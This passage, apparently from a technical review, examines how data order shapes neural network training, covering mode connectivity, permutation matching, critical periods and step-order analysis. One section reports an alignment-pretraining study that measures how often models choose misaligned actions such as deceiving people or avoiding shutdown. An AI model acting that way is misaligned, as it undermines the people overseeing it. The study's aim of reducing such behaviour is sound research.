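5. Do the same for the other layers in random order, and keep going until nothing changes.

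If A is the two-unit network above and B is its swapped copy, A's first unit scores −2 with B's first unit and 2 with B's second. Keeping the order gives a total score of −4 and swapping gives 4, so the algorithm swaps the units and the barrier disappears. The algorithm took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers and 194 seconds for a ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width.

The third method directly adjusts the order of B's units to lower the loss halfway between A and the reordered B. It gave the lowest barriers, but only by a small margin, and it took much more computation.

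### Where matching works and where it fails

After weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier on the straight line between two widened ResNets trained independently on CIFAR-10, the first such result for ResNets. At normal width a barrier remained, but it shrank as the networks became wider. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, matching lowered the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that using wider networks would lower it further.

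Widening a network may not always help, though. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. They showed that the barrier after matching falls, rises and then falls again as width increases, a pattern called double descent.

Ainsworth and colleagues could not remove the barriers between networks in the first stages of training, but matching became more successful as training went on. The early failure was mostly a weakness of the search for a good reordering of neurons. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, matched two VGG-16 networks at the end of training and applied the same reordering to earlier versions saved from the same two runs. The error barrier was 3% to 8% at every point in training,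 compared with about 70% between the finished networks without matching. A good reordering therefore existed throughout training, but weight matching missed it early on because it relies on large weights, which appear only later.

Matched networks seem to be similar even in which of their weights can be deleted. Sharma and colleagues pruned one network by repeatedly deleting its smallest weights and retraining it, then deleted the corresponding weights in a second, matched network. After retraining, the second network reached full accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights. Making the same deletions without matching the networks did not work.

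Ainsworth and colleagues also list failures that neither width nor training time explains. Matching did not work for VGG networks on handwritten digits, for simple networks trained on the same digits with an unsuitable learning rate, or for ConvNeXt, a newer image design with few permutation symmetries. None of these failures refutes the conjecture, because a better order of the units might exist. The quality of the search matters, since accuracy at the midpoint dropped from 51% to about 7% when they limited their algorithm to a single pass through the layers of ResNet-50. They acknowledge that the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove for a network of realistic width because there are so many possible orders.

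### Two networks or many

Removing the barrier between two networks is easier than bringing many networks into one basin. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two versions of the conjecture:

- **Weak connectivity:** for any two networks, some reordering of one of them removes the barrier. Each pair may need a different reordering.
- **Strong connectivity:** each network has a single reordering, and once every network is in its new order, no barrier remains between any two of them.

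Only strong connectivity would mean that the landscape is a single basin apart from permutations. Sharma and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments supported only the weak version. To test the strong version, they trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but it stayed much higher than when they matched A directly to B.

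Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, ran a harder test with five ResNet-20 networks. They averaged the parameters of all five with random weightings and compared the averaged network's accuracy with the mean accuracy of the original five. On CIFAR-10, the averaged network was 72 percentage points worse without matching, 26 points worse when they matched four of the networks to the fifth, and 15 points worse when they matched all five to one another. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding drops were 68, 45 and 41 points.

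Better searches might reduce these losses. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out a flaw in Git Re-Basin's method for merging several networks. The method matches each network to the average of the others, but that average may not lie in any basin. It still worked well on an easy task, where Ainsworth and colleagues merged five digit classifiers into one network with a test accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 98.5% to 98.7% for the originals. Strong connectivity is therefore plausible for easy tasks and perhaps for very wide networks, but most of the evidence so far is against it for networks of ordinary size.

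### Transformers and other symmetries

Transformers have symmetries other than permutations of neurons. An attention layer compares two positions in a text by multiplying a query, computed from one position, by a key, computed from the other. If both are single numbers, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 give the same product as weights of 6 and 1. If they are vectors, we can transform the queries with any invertible matrix, as long as we transform the keys to cancel it. Two models could therefore have identical attention but very different weights that no permutation would align.

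In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed four kinds of transformation: permutations, semi-permutations (a looser form), orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections), and general invertible maps. Using these, they found straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained image transformers, and between GPT-2 models. They report that these are the first such paths found for these kinds of model. Li and Shen found small barriers between models with billions of parameters, which suggests that larger transformers can also be matched well.

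*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) found that permutations are enough to remove the barriers in mixture-of-experts models, a newer design in which each layer contains several small networks and passes each input to only a few of them. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies how the symmetries of attention affect straight paths, with tests on image and text transformers of up to 12 layers.

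A result on linear networks helps explain why permutations matter. In a linear network with square, invertible weight matrices, the zero-loss solutions form two separate pieces, distinguished by the sign of a determinant. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, with at least two hidden units, permutations are enough to connect all the solutions, possibly along a curve. Swapping two units flips the sign of the determinant and so moves a solution from one piece to the other. A network with a single hidden unit has no units to swap, so the solutions of ab = 1 in the discussion of *Race Along Rashomon Ridge* remained separate.

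### Equal loss, no barrier and the same function

All of these transformations can reveal that two networks lie in the same basin, but none changes the function a network computes. Calling two networks "the same up to symmetry" therefore conflates three claims: that they have equal loss, that a suitable transformation leaves no barrier on the straight line between them, and that they give the same outputs on new inputs.

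Solutions in the same basin can compute different functions. In the two-weight model from the previous section, the solutions (1, 0) and (1, −2) share a basin for example A but give different predictions on example B.

Two networks can also compute the same function even though no permutation removes the barrier between them. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small classifiers for points in a square, where a point is positive if its first coordinate is below 0 and its second is above 0. Each network has two hidden layers of two units. Network A in effect checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, while network B does this in the opposite order. Working through the weights shows that the networks give identical outputs everywhere in the square. Yet none of the four possible reorderings of the hidden units removes the barrier, because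 a permutation cannot move a unit from one layer to another.

| Pair of networks | Equal loss | No barrier after reordering | Same outputs on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-unit network and its swapped copy | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) and (1, −2), trained on A only | yes | yes | no |
| The two classifiers of Ainsworth and colleagues | yes | no | yes, within the square |

Entezari and colleagues do not fully separate these claims. Their paper discusses what would follow if all basins were basically the same function, but in slides about the same work they describe the aim as averaging the weights of functionally diverse networks in one basin. That would be pointless if every network in the basin computed the same function.

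Trained networks with equal loss do not always compute the same function. Draxler and colleagues found at most a 70% overlap between the errors of two equally good classifiers. The differences may be larger on unusual inputs, where the training data do not determine the answer, than on ordinary test images.

### Language models that generalise differently

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pre-trained language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models were right about 84% of the time, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples. But their accuracy varied widely on sentences designed to expose shortcuts.

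One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This works on most ordinary examples but fails on pairs such as "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge". In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested whether the differences between models from this experiment correspond to barriers. They measured the ordinary test loss on straight lines between the models and found two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between the two. One cluster relied on shared words, while the other took account of sentence structure, although it had a structural shortcut of its own. A model's cluster predicted its performance on the trick sentences much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

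They found similar clusters in models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. There, models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as fine-tuning continued, so longer training would probably not have brought the two groups together.

Reordering the units did not help either. When Juneja and colleagues applied the matching methods of Git Re-Basin within each attention head, the best order they found was the existing one. This makes sense, because all the models started from the same pre-trained network. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that a better permutation might exist, and their 2022 experiments predate the wider set of symmetries that Theus and colleagues considered. But even if a better search found a path without a barrier, the models at its ends would still judge the trick sentences differently, so they would not be the same function.

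The fine-tuning runs differed only in their random seed, which set both the data order and the initial weights of the final classification layer. Data order may therefore have contributed to the split, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the initial weights in this experiment.

Lubana and colleagues studied a similar split in the image classifiers that relied on an added box. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both still perform as well after the same changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the picture behind it. They conjecture that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks, even after accounting for symmetries, the networks must work differently. They do not claim the reverse, and point out that a straight low-loss path can join two linear models with different mechanisms. The conjecture conflicts with the two classifiers for points in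 a square, unless it applies only to networks that ordinary training reaches, or unless moving a unit between layers counts as a symmetry.

The conjecture was still useful in practice. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which had the box, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. With a small learning rate, accuracy was 75.8% on images without a box, 17.5% with a randomly placed box, and 90.1% when they kept the box but replaced the picture, so the networks still relied on the box. The researchers then added one term to the loss that creates a barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks, and another that encourages similar internal responses with and without the box. Accuracy rose to 73.4% with a randomly placed box and fell to 8.75%, about chance, with a replaced picture.

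### What ensembles reveal

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Reordering a network's units does not change its predictions, so if independent runs all reached the same function up to permutation, an ensemble would be no better than one of its members. Lion and colleagues found clear gains from ensembles of five independently trained ResNet-20 networks. They also built ensembles within a single basin by training one network for a while, then continuing from that point five times with different batch orders.

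| Images | Average single network | Five networks in one basin | Five independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.4% | 59.8% | 62.9% |

Ensembles of independent networks did better than a typical single network, so these classifiers cannot all compute the same function. Ensembles within one basin also did better, even though their members shared a start and differed only in the order of later batches. Reshuffling alone can therefore produce networks that make different mistakes with no loss barrier between them.

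Independent networks still had the advantage on the two harder data sets, but much of it came from what they had learned and did not require separate basins. When Lion and colleagues trained networks inside one basin to imitate independent networks' predictions, the resulting ensemble closed a large part of the gap. One basin can evidently contain functions almost as varied as those found in several, but ordinary training from a shared start does not find them.

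### What uniqueness would mean for training order

If, despite this evidence, training to convergence on a data set D always led to the same function, F(D), whatever the starting point, there would be two consequences for training order.

If all minima were the same function up to symmetry, the order of a fixed mixture of data would not matter, because every shuffle would produce the same function, F(D). No early event in training could have a lasting effect on behaviour. This is roughly true of average accuracy, which hardly varied between the BERT runs or between Lion and colleagues' classifiers. It is not true of individual predictions, and it is even less true of behaviour on unusual inputs.

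If all minima of a loss were the same function up to symmetry, a network trained to convergence on D₁ and then on D₂ would end at F(D₂), the function shared by all minima of the loss on D₂, exactly as if it had never trained on D₁. Pre-training would also be pointless, because a network with random weights would reach the same function by training on the fine-tuning data alone.

Real networks do not behave like this. Fine-tuned language models retain much information that is not in their fine-tuning data. The largest Pythia model could also reproduce text from early in training. Lesci and colleagues found that the average trace a text left in the model eventually stopped shrinking.

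Neither pre-training nor fine-tuning usually runs to convergence, so we can infer little about networks that stop much earlier from where training would eventually end. The result would depend on how far and in which direction the last steps moved the parameters, as it does in the single bowl from the beginning of the report, which shows strong recency even though its minimum is unique.

Even full convergence on the last data would not erase the effect of earlier data if the last data left part of the function undetermined. In the two-weight model, training on example B alone from (0, 0) ends at (−0.6, −0.8), with a prediction of −0.6 on example A. Training on A first and then on B ends at (0.04, −1.28), with a prediction of 0.04 on A. Both networks fit B perfectly and no barrier separates them, but their predictions on A differ by 0.64 because only one was trained on A. Fine-tuning data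 usually cover only a small part of what a language model can do, so most of its behaviour, like the prediction on A, can still depend on earlier training.

Permutation symmetry helps explain why runs can reach equally low loss with very different parameters. When networks start from different random parameters, much of the difference between them comes from the order of their units and is not evidence of path dependence. This explanation is weaker for runs that start from the same parameters and differ only in batch order, because their units begin in the same positions. Yet, as Sharma and colleagues note, such runs can end in different basins in all but small networks, so the early batches must sometimes make them diverge.

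## Whether early training fixes what late data can change

If a different batch order can send a network into another basin only near the start of training, then early training may select a basin and late data may move the network around within it. This could explain both why some early effects last and why late data can still change behaviour quickly.

### The copy-and-retrain test

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a test of when a network commits to a basin:

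1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies of it.
2. Train both copies to the end, with different batch orders and different random alterations of the images (a common way to add variety to a data set).
3. Measure the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the finished copies. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends.
4. Repeat with other values of k.

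They averaged nine measurements for each k and treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier. When k was 0, the copies shared only their starting parameters, and the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one trained on handwritten digits. As k grew, the barrier shrank and then disappeared.

| Network | Images | Barrier gone after | Share of training |
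|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | no barrier from the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes through the data | 20% |

These figures measure error on new images. On the training images, the barrier for ResNet-50 disappeared later, and Inception-v3 still had one at the latest copying point tested. The commitment to a basin is therefore less clear-cut on ImageNet than on the smaller data sets.

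Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps regardless of k, restarting the learning-rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original test. Di Carlo and colleagues later repeated the test with a deeper network, ResNet-110, on CIFAR-100, and the loss on the straight line was again lower when the copies were made later.

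### A chaotic phase and a stable one

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, ran the same test while tracking several other properties of the networks. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two to three passes through the data were enough to determine the final basin. They describe training as a short chaotic phase, in which small differences between batches decide the basin, followed by a long stable phase. The pattern also appeared with a constant learning rate, so later drops in the rate cannot be the cause.

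One of the other properties was the tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, it is the product

kernel(x, x′) = (gradient of the output for x) · (gradient of the output for x′)

where each gradient is taken with respect to the parameters. The kernel indicates how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. In the linear models of the earlier sections, it is simply the overlap between the two inputs, and it never changes. In a real network, it changes as the parameters move. Fort and colleagues found that it changed rapidly during the chaotic phase and slowly, at a steady rate, afterwards.

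They also trained networks normally up to some point and then continued as if the network were linear, which freezes the kernel. Freezing the kernel after three or four passes gave an error at least three times lower than freezing it at the start. Freezing it after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes worked about as well as ordinary training. Early training thus seems to settle the basin quickly and to determine a good part of how examples affect one another, but how they affect one another keeps changing long after the basin is settled.

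As in Lion and colleagues' experiments, networks in the same basin still labelled some test images differently, but they disagreed less than networks copied during the chaotic phase. The later the networks were copied, the closer they were at the end of training.

### The effect of changing one weight

In the copy-and-retrain test, the two copies see different batches at every step after the split, so the test cannot isolate the effect of a single early difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to some step, copied it, and slightly changed the parameters of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations to the data. Without the parameter change, the two copies finished training identical, so any difference between the changed and unchanged copies came from that change.

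The experiments moved the parameters either in the direction of a training step on an independently chosen batch or in a random direction. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of the first kind at the start of training, with only 0.01% of the size of the initial weights, produced a large barrier on the straight line between the finished networks. Changing a single weight also did so. Swapping two of the first batches would therefore probably have the same effect.

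This sensitivity declined quickly. After about 125 steps, or 0.5% of training, the same disturbances led to much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only disturbances of about 10% of the size of the initial weights still produced a barrier. The networks kept becoming more stable throughout training, so the boundary between the chaotic and stable phases depends on the size of the disturbance.

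Sensitivity can decline like this in a model with two parameters, a and b, and the output ab. Suppose the loss is ½(ab − 1)² and the learning rate is 0.1. From a = b = 0.01, training leads to (1, 1). If we subtract 0.03 from a at the start, training leads to a point close to (−1, −1), on the other side of a loss barrier of ½. After 40 steps without a disturbance, a and b have both grown to about 0.42, and we would have to subtract more than 0.83 from a to end up on the other side of the barrier. Both solutions give the same output, so the disturbance changes which basin training reaches but not how the trained model behaves.

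In the real networks, the behaviour probably changed as well. Kwok and colleagues tried to remove the barriers by reordering the hidden units, but this did not lower them. A better search might find a suitable order, but the same method reduces barriers between networks with different starting points, which should be harder to match. Earlier and larger disturbances also made the networks' internal responses less similar. Averaging the outputs of the two ResNets gave higher accuracy the more those responses differed.

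Longer warm-up, larger batches and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, while the Adam optimiser and a penalty on large weights made it less stable. Even a wide network with a long warm-up had barriers after a disturbance at the start of training.

### When pre-training makes fine-tuning less stable

Pre-trained networks were far more stable than networks with random weights. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and also ran the experiment with the datasets swapped. In both directions, fine-tuning was more stable after full pre-training than after 0.24% of it. Fine-tuning was also more stable going from 100 classes to 10 than from 10 to 100.

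Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. The researchers fine-tuned BERT models after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. The model with the most pre-training had the highest barriers on two of the five tasks: deciding whether a sentence answers a question and deciding whether one text implies another. Longer pre-training could also make fine-tuning on mathematics problems less stable for OLMo, a model with about one billion parameters.

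Kwok and colleagues suggest that the models may have become too specialised to their pre-training data. They note that, before fine-tuning, the longest-trained BERT was less accurate than the others on the two tasks. But all the models scored between 44% and 54%, which is close to guessing on tasks with two possible answers. Although the longest-trained model was less stable, it was the most accurate on both tasks after fine-tuning.

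These results count against the idea that pre-training alone selects the basin, because small disturbances during fine-tuning led to different basins. The BERT models of Juneja and colleagues, all fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, also split into two clusters. Fine-tuning on a new data set can apparently have its own chaotic phase.

### Blurred images and critical learning periods

These tests changed only the parameters or the order of the data, not the content of the early data, so they cannot establish whether early content has a lasting effect. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, examined this with an experiment modelled on childhood cataracts, which can permanently impair vision if surgery comes too late. They first trained a classifier on blurred CIFAR-10 images, then on sharp ones for 160 passes, the same number used for a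 network trained only on sharp images.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes but started at different times. It lowered accuracy most when it started around the thirtieth pass, and little or not at all when it started late in training. The drop was larger in deeper networks.

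How well networks recovered depended heavily on the kind of early data. They recovered quickly from training on upside-down images or consistently scrambled labels. Pure noise did less damage than blur, perhaps because a network can learn from blurred images that fine detail is irrelevant, while it learns almost nothing from noise. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that networks that can compute only linear functions have similar critical periods, which depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data.

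One explanation is that blurred images lead the network into a bad basin. Achille and colleagues doubt this because the damage increased gradually with the time spent training on blurred images, whereas a network should either escape a bad basin or stay in it. This argument counts against a single bad basin, but it is weaker if there are many basins of varying quality. Achille and colleagues instead propose that networks pass through a narrow region of high curvature as they learn useful features and then enter a wide valley, where they become trapped if the data change.

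The learning rate may explain much of the effect. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the damage in a ResNet-18 whose learning rate fell by 3% after each pass. After 100 passes on degraded images, the rate was below 5% of its initial value, so the network was taking very small steps when the sharp images were introduced. Resetting the rate to its initial value then nearly closed the accuracy gap. In a related experiment, the network trained first on only 1,000 images and then on the full data set, and the reset removed the gap completely.

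Achille and colleagues had ruled out this explanation because they also found critical periods with a constant learning rate. But the constant rate in their main test was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual initial rate, so the network never took large steps. Pawlak found that a higher rate after the switch consistently led to better recovery.

Some damage may be more persistent. When Pawlak degraded the early images of only some classes, the network later confused those classes with others even though its overall accuracy was high. These errors responded less to a change in the learning rate.

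### Other domains before English

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) reports a similar experiment with language models of about 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters. In the first half of training, the models were trained on either English or another domain (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, every fourth step used the other domain and the rest used English. At all three sizes, models that began with the other domain had a higher final loss on English.

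The experiment does not separate the effect of order from the effect of the amount of English. English made up 87.5% of all steps for the models that began with it and 37.5% for the others. Training on less English should raise the loss on English in any order, unless the models had already learned all they could from it. Harwani and Zheng consider each half of training long enough for the models to largely converge, but the largest model saw only about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, which is very little for its size.

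They also tested a remedy, which replaced the data in 30% of the steps throughout training with English text from a fixed sample. This reduced both the loss on English and the average loss over the two domains. But it also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56%, making the overall mixture more balanced, so the benefit may not have come from seeing English early.

Their image experiments are more informative about lasting effects. Small classifiers were first trained on images with either random or correct labels, and then all went through the same long second phase. The narrow networks that began with random labels never caught up with those that began with correct ones, even though they had largely forgotten the random labels. Very wide networks ended with almost the same accuracy whichever data came first. Early and late data mostly activated different hidden units in the wide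 networks, but shared more units in the narrow ones. This fits the earlier evidence on overlap inside the network.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* controls the amount of data better, because it keeps the text samples fixed and changes only their order. It sorts them by the age at which people usually learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs, and compares these orders with a random shuffle. It trains models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. With every data order, the smallest models went through the same phases in the same sequence, but spent different amounts of time in each. Finding the same phases is not very surprising, because one statistical model defined them for all the data orders together, but their sequence could still have differed.

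Some specific abilities did depend on the order. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, and reversing that order removed much of the gain. The smallest models benefited most, and those with 410 million parameters did not benefit. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting also changed when the models saw different sources, for example by putting more computer code early, so we can't attribute these effects to the difficulty of the language itself.

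Differences in stability between the orders also narrowed at 410 million parameters and remained small at one billion. As with the image classifiers, larger models seem less sensitive to the order of their data, at least when they are eventually trained on all of it.

### Teaching good behaviour early or late

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether text about AI systems affects how a language model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave as their developers intend in high-stakes situations. They tested the models with questions that offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. When the documents appeared throughout training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9% on questions about situations like those in the documents.

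Much of this effect survived post-training, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Post-training used about 4 billion tokens of conversations, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. But its safety data mostly concerned misuse by people, so it may not have conflicted much with what the model had learned from the documents.

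Tice and colleagues also tested timing by adding the documents only in the last 9% or the last 1% of training before post-training. Before post-training, later placement produced the largest changes in behaviour. After post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the last 1%, although the first was trained on about ten times as many synthetic tokens. Each version was trained only once, so the two-point difference may not be meaningful.

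This is good evidence that late data can be very effective, but it does not compare early with late placement, because the model with documents throughout training also saw them late and no model saw them only early. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model worse at first when they were spread throughout training, but after post-training it surprisingly did better than the model without them. The harm lasted when the documents came only late in training.

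Research on other safety data suggests that the best time to introduce it depends on how the finished model is used, and is not always as late as possible. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting the safety data after 20% or 60% of pre-training produced the safest models under ordinary text generation. With a modified generation method that steers the model away from unsafe text, the earliest start worked best.

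The clearest advantage for early data appears in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), which trained models on abstract data before, during or after ordinary language pre-training, then fine-tuned each one to answer questions. Abstract data led to lasting gains when it came first, smaller ones when it was inserted midway, and no average gain when it came last, even at the best learning rate tested. This is the opposite of a recency effect. It is also hard to explain by the amount of language data, because language training paused during the insertions and then resumed.

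### Whether early data selects a basin

The copy-and-retrain results support the division of labour in a limited sense. After the chaotic phase, reshuffling the same data no longer moves an image classifier into a different basin, although it can still change individual predictions. But if changing one weight is enough to change the basin, then the basin depends more on chance than on what the network learned from its early examples. Settling into a basin early is therefore weak evidence that the content of early data has a lasting influence.

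The timing of the blur experiments does not fit either. Fort and colleagues found that the first two or three passes through CIFAR-10 determine which basin ResNet-20 ends up in, while blur did the most damage to Achille and colleagues' network when it started around the thirtieth pass. The networks differed, but a tenfold gap suggests that the two experiments measured different things. The success of a higher learning rate also suggests that much of the damage was not permanent.

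The idea is even harder to apply to language models, which usually see their pre-training data about once, so "two to three passes" has no direct equivalent. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which models acquired basic linguistic abilities between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and made most of their gains on other tasks between 10,000 and 100,000. These stages describe what a model can do, but do not establish when, or whether, it settles into a basin.

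A more plausible view is that early training builds features that later training uses. Fort and colleagues' kernel measurements fit this view, since they show that the way examples affect one another changes fastest at the start. This view would also explain why abstract data helped most at the beginning, and why blurred images, which lack the detail needed for some features, did more damage than upside-down ones. However, the kernel keeps changing throughout training, so later data can still revise those features.

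One could test whether basins play any part in this by training two copies of a network on different early data, then on the same long sequence of later batches. One would then compare their behaviour and measure the loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. If they behaved differently but there was no barrier, the early data would have had a lasting effect without selecting a different basin.

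## Explanations from single steps: curvature, learning rate and optimiser memory

Basins and barriers describe where training can end up, but data order first matters on a much smaller scale, between one training step and the next. We can explain its effect at that scale using only the slope and curvature of the loss at the network's current position and the optimiser's settings.

### Swapping two steps

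Suppose a network takes one step on data set A and one on data set B. Call the gradients at the starting point gA and gB, the curvatures (Hessians) HA and HB, and the learning rate r. The step on A moves the parameters by −r gA. This also changes the slope of B's loss, and multiplying the move by B's curvature gives the size of the change. The second step therefore follows the gradient

gB − r HB gA

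and the network ends at

start − r gA − r gB + r² HB gA

If B comes first, the last term is r² HA gB and everything else is the same. Subtracting one end point from the other gives

(end of A then B) − (end of B then A) = r² (HB gA − HA gB)

apart from terms in r³ and higher powers of r.

The last term in each end point is a correction. When A comes first, r² HB gA cancels part of the first move, −r gA, in directions where B's loss curves upwards. The second gradient is computed after the first step has moved the weights, so the second step can partly undo the first, which produces a recency effect with only two steps.

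In the one-parameter example, with x at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradients are −1 for A and 1 for B, and both curvatures are 1. The formula gives 0.01 × (−1 − 1), or −0.02. Calculating the steps directly gives the same difference. A then B moves x from 0 to 0.1 to −0.01, while B then A moves it from 0 to −0.1 to 0.01, and −0.01 − 0.01 is −0.02.

For the linear model with overlapping inputs, the difference works out as

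r² s (eA xB − eB xA)

where xA and xB are the two inputs, eA and eB are the errors on them (prediction minus target), and s is the overlap. If the inputs do not overlap, the steps can change places with no effect at all. The same overlap that determines how much one lesson damages another thus also determines how much their order matters.

### The Lie bracket on real networks

The quantity HB gA − HA gB is called a Lie bracket. Each data set defines a vector field, which assigns to every point in parameter space an arrow in the direction of a gradient step from there. The Lie bracket of two vector fields measures how far apart two networks with the same starting parameters end up if they follow the fields briefly in opposite orders.

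The post *the training example lie bracket* computed this quantity for pairs of individual training examples in an MXResNet, a relative of the ResNet image classifiers. The network's loss function had some flaws as a probabilistic model, and the features these flaws affected tended to be more sensitive to order. The post hypothesises that the flaws caused the sensitivity. One reader objected that the bracket assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, whereas this network was trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. The objection is serious because such averages change how the effect of order depends on the learning rate.

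For plain gradient descent, there is good evidence that the formula works over short stretches. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* used it to predict which of two orders would give a lower loss on a third data set, E. The predicted difference in loss is

r² gE · (HB gA − HA gB)

where gE is the gradient of E's loss. In 1,020 trials with a Llama model of about one billion parameters, in which only part of the last layer was trainable, this picked the better order 93.0% of the time when each data set had one step. With 20 steps on each, it was right 81.5% of the time, and with 50 steps 65.3%, where guessing would give 50%. A prediction from the slope and curvature at the starting point therefore loses much of its value within a hundred steps.

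The difference that a swap leaves in the weights also fades. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) trained pairs of four-billion-parameter Qwen models on two sources in opposite orders, then gave both models in each pair the same further batches from a third source. In 18 of 20 runs, the difference between the two models initially pointed along the predicted bracket. The median share remaining in that direction was 27% after four further updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. These figures may overstate the fading, because a difference that had only changed direction would also count as lost.

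While the difference lasts, it is surprisingly concentrated in a few tokens. In the same model, giving less weight during training to the ten tokens with the largest share of the loss gap, as predicted from the bracket, closed a median of 32% of the gap. Doing the same with equally frequent tokens that did not have a large predicted share had almost no effect.

### From one swap to whole blocks

Learning rates for language models are small. At r = 0.0003, r² is roughly a ten-millionth, so swapping two neighbouring batches changes almost nothing unless the curvature is enormous. A strong recency effect has to come from many such swaps whose effects all point in the same direction.

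Reversing the order of n steps on A followed by n steps on B takes n² swaps of neighbouring steps, because every A step has to pass every B step. To a first approximation, the difference between the two orders is therefore n² times the bracket term. For comparison, the exact difference in the one-parameter example is −2(1 − 0.9ⁿ)².

| Steps on each data set | Swaps | Approximate difference | Exact difference |
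|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 25 | −0.50 | −0.34 |
| 20 | 400 | −8.00 | −1.54 |

The effect grows quickly at first, but it cannot exceed 2, the distance between the two targets. The approximation fails once the product of the learning rate, the number of steps and the curvature is close to 1. A block with enough steps can therefore have a large recency effect, however small the learning rate.

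Shuffling prevents most of this build-up. With 20 steps on each data set, training on all of A before B puts A first in all 400 pairs of steps. In a random shuffle, the number of pairs with A first and the number with B first typically differ by only about 74. With 1,000 steps on each, the typical difference is about 26,000 out of a million pairs. Swapping two neighbouring steps is therefore a poor guide to fine-tuning, in which all the new data come after all the old.

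Dherin, Avelin and colleagues derived the general version in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025). Reversing any sequence of batches changes the end point by r² times the sum of the brackets of all pairs, plus higher-order terms. Their results suggest that the higher-order terms matter in practice, as they do in the table.

Near a minimum, we can avoid this problem by following the influence of each batch directly. Dherin and colleagues treat each batch as the full data plus a random deviation in the gradient. In a direction with curvature h, the deviation of a batch from k steps ago contributes to the current parameters with a weight of

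r (1 − r h)ᵏ

The newest batch has the most influence, and the influence of older batches shrinks by a constant factor at every step. How quickly it shrinks depends on the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.1, a batch's influence halves in about 7 steps if the curvature is 1, and in about 6,900 steps if the curvature is 0.001.

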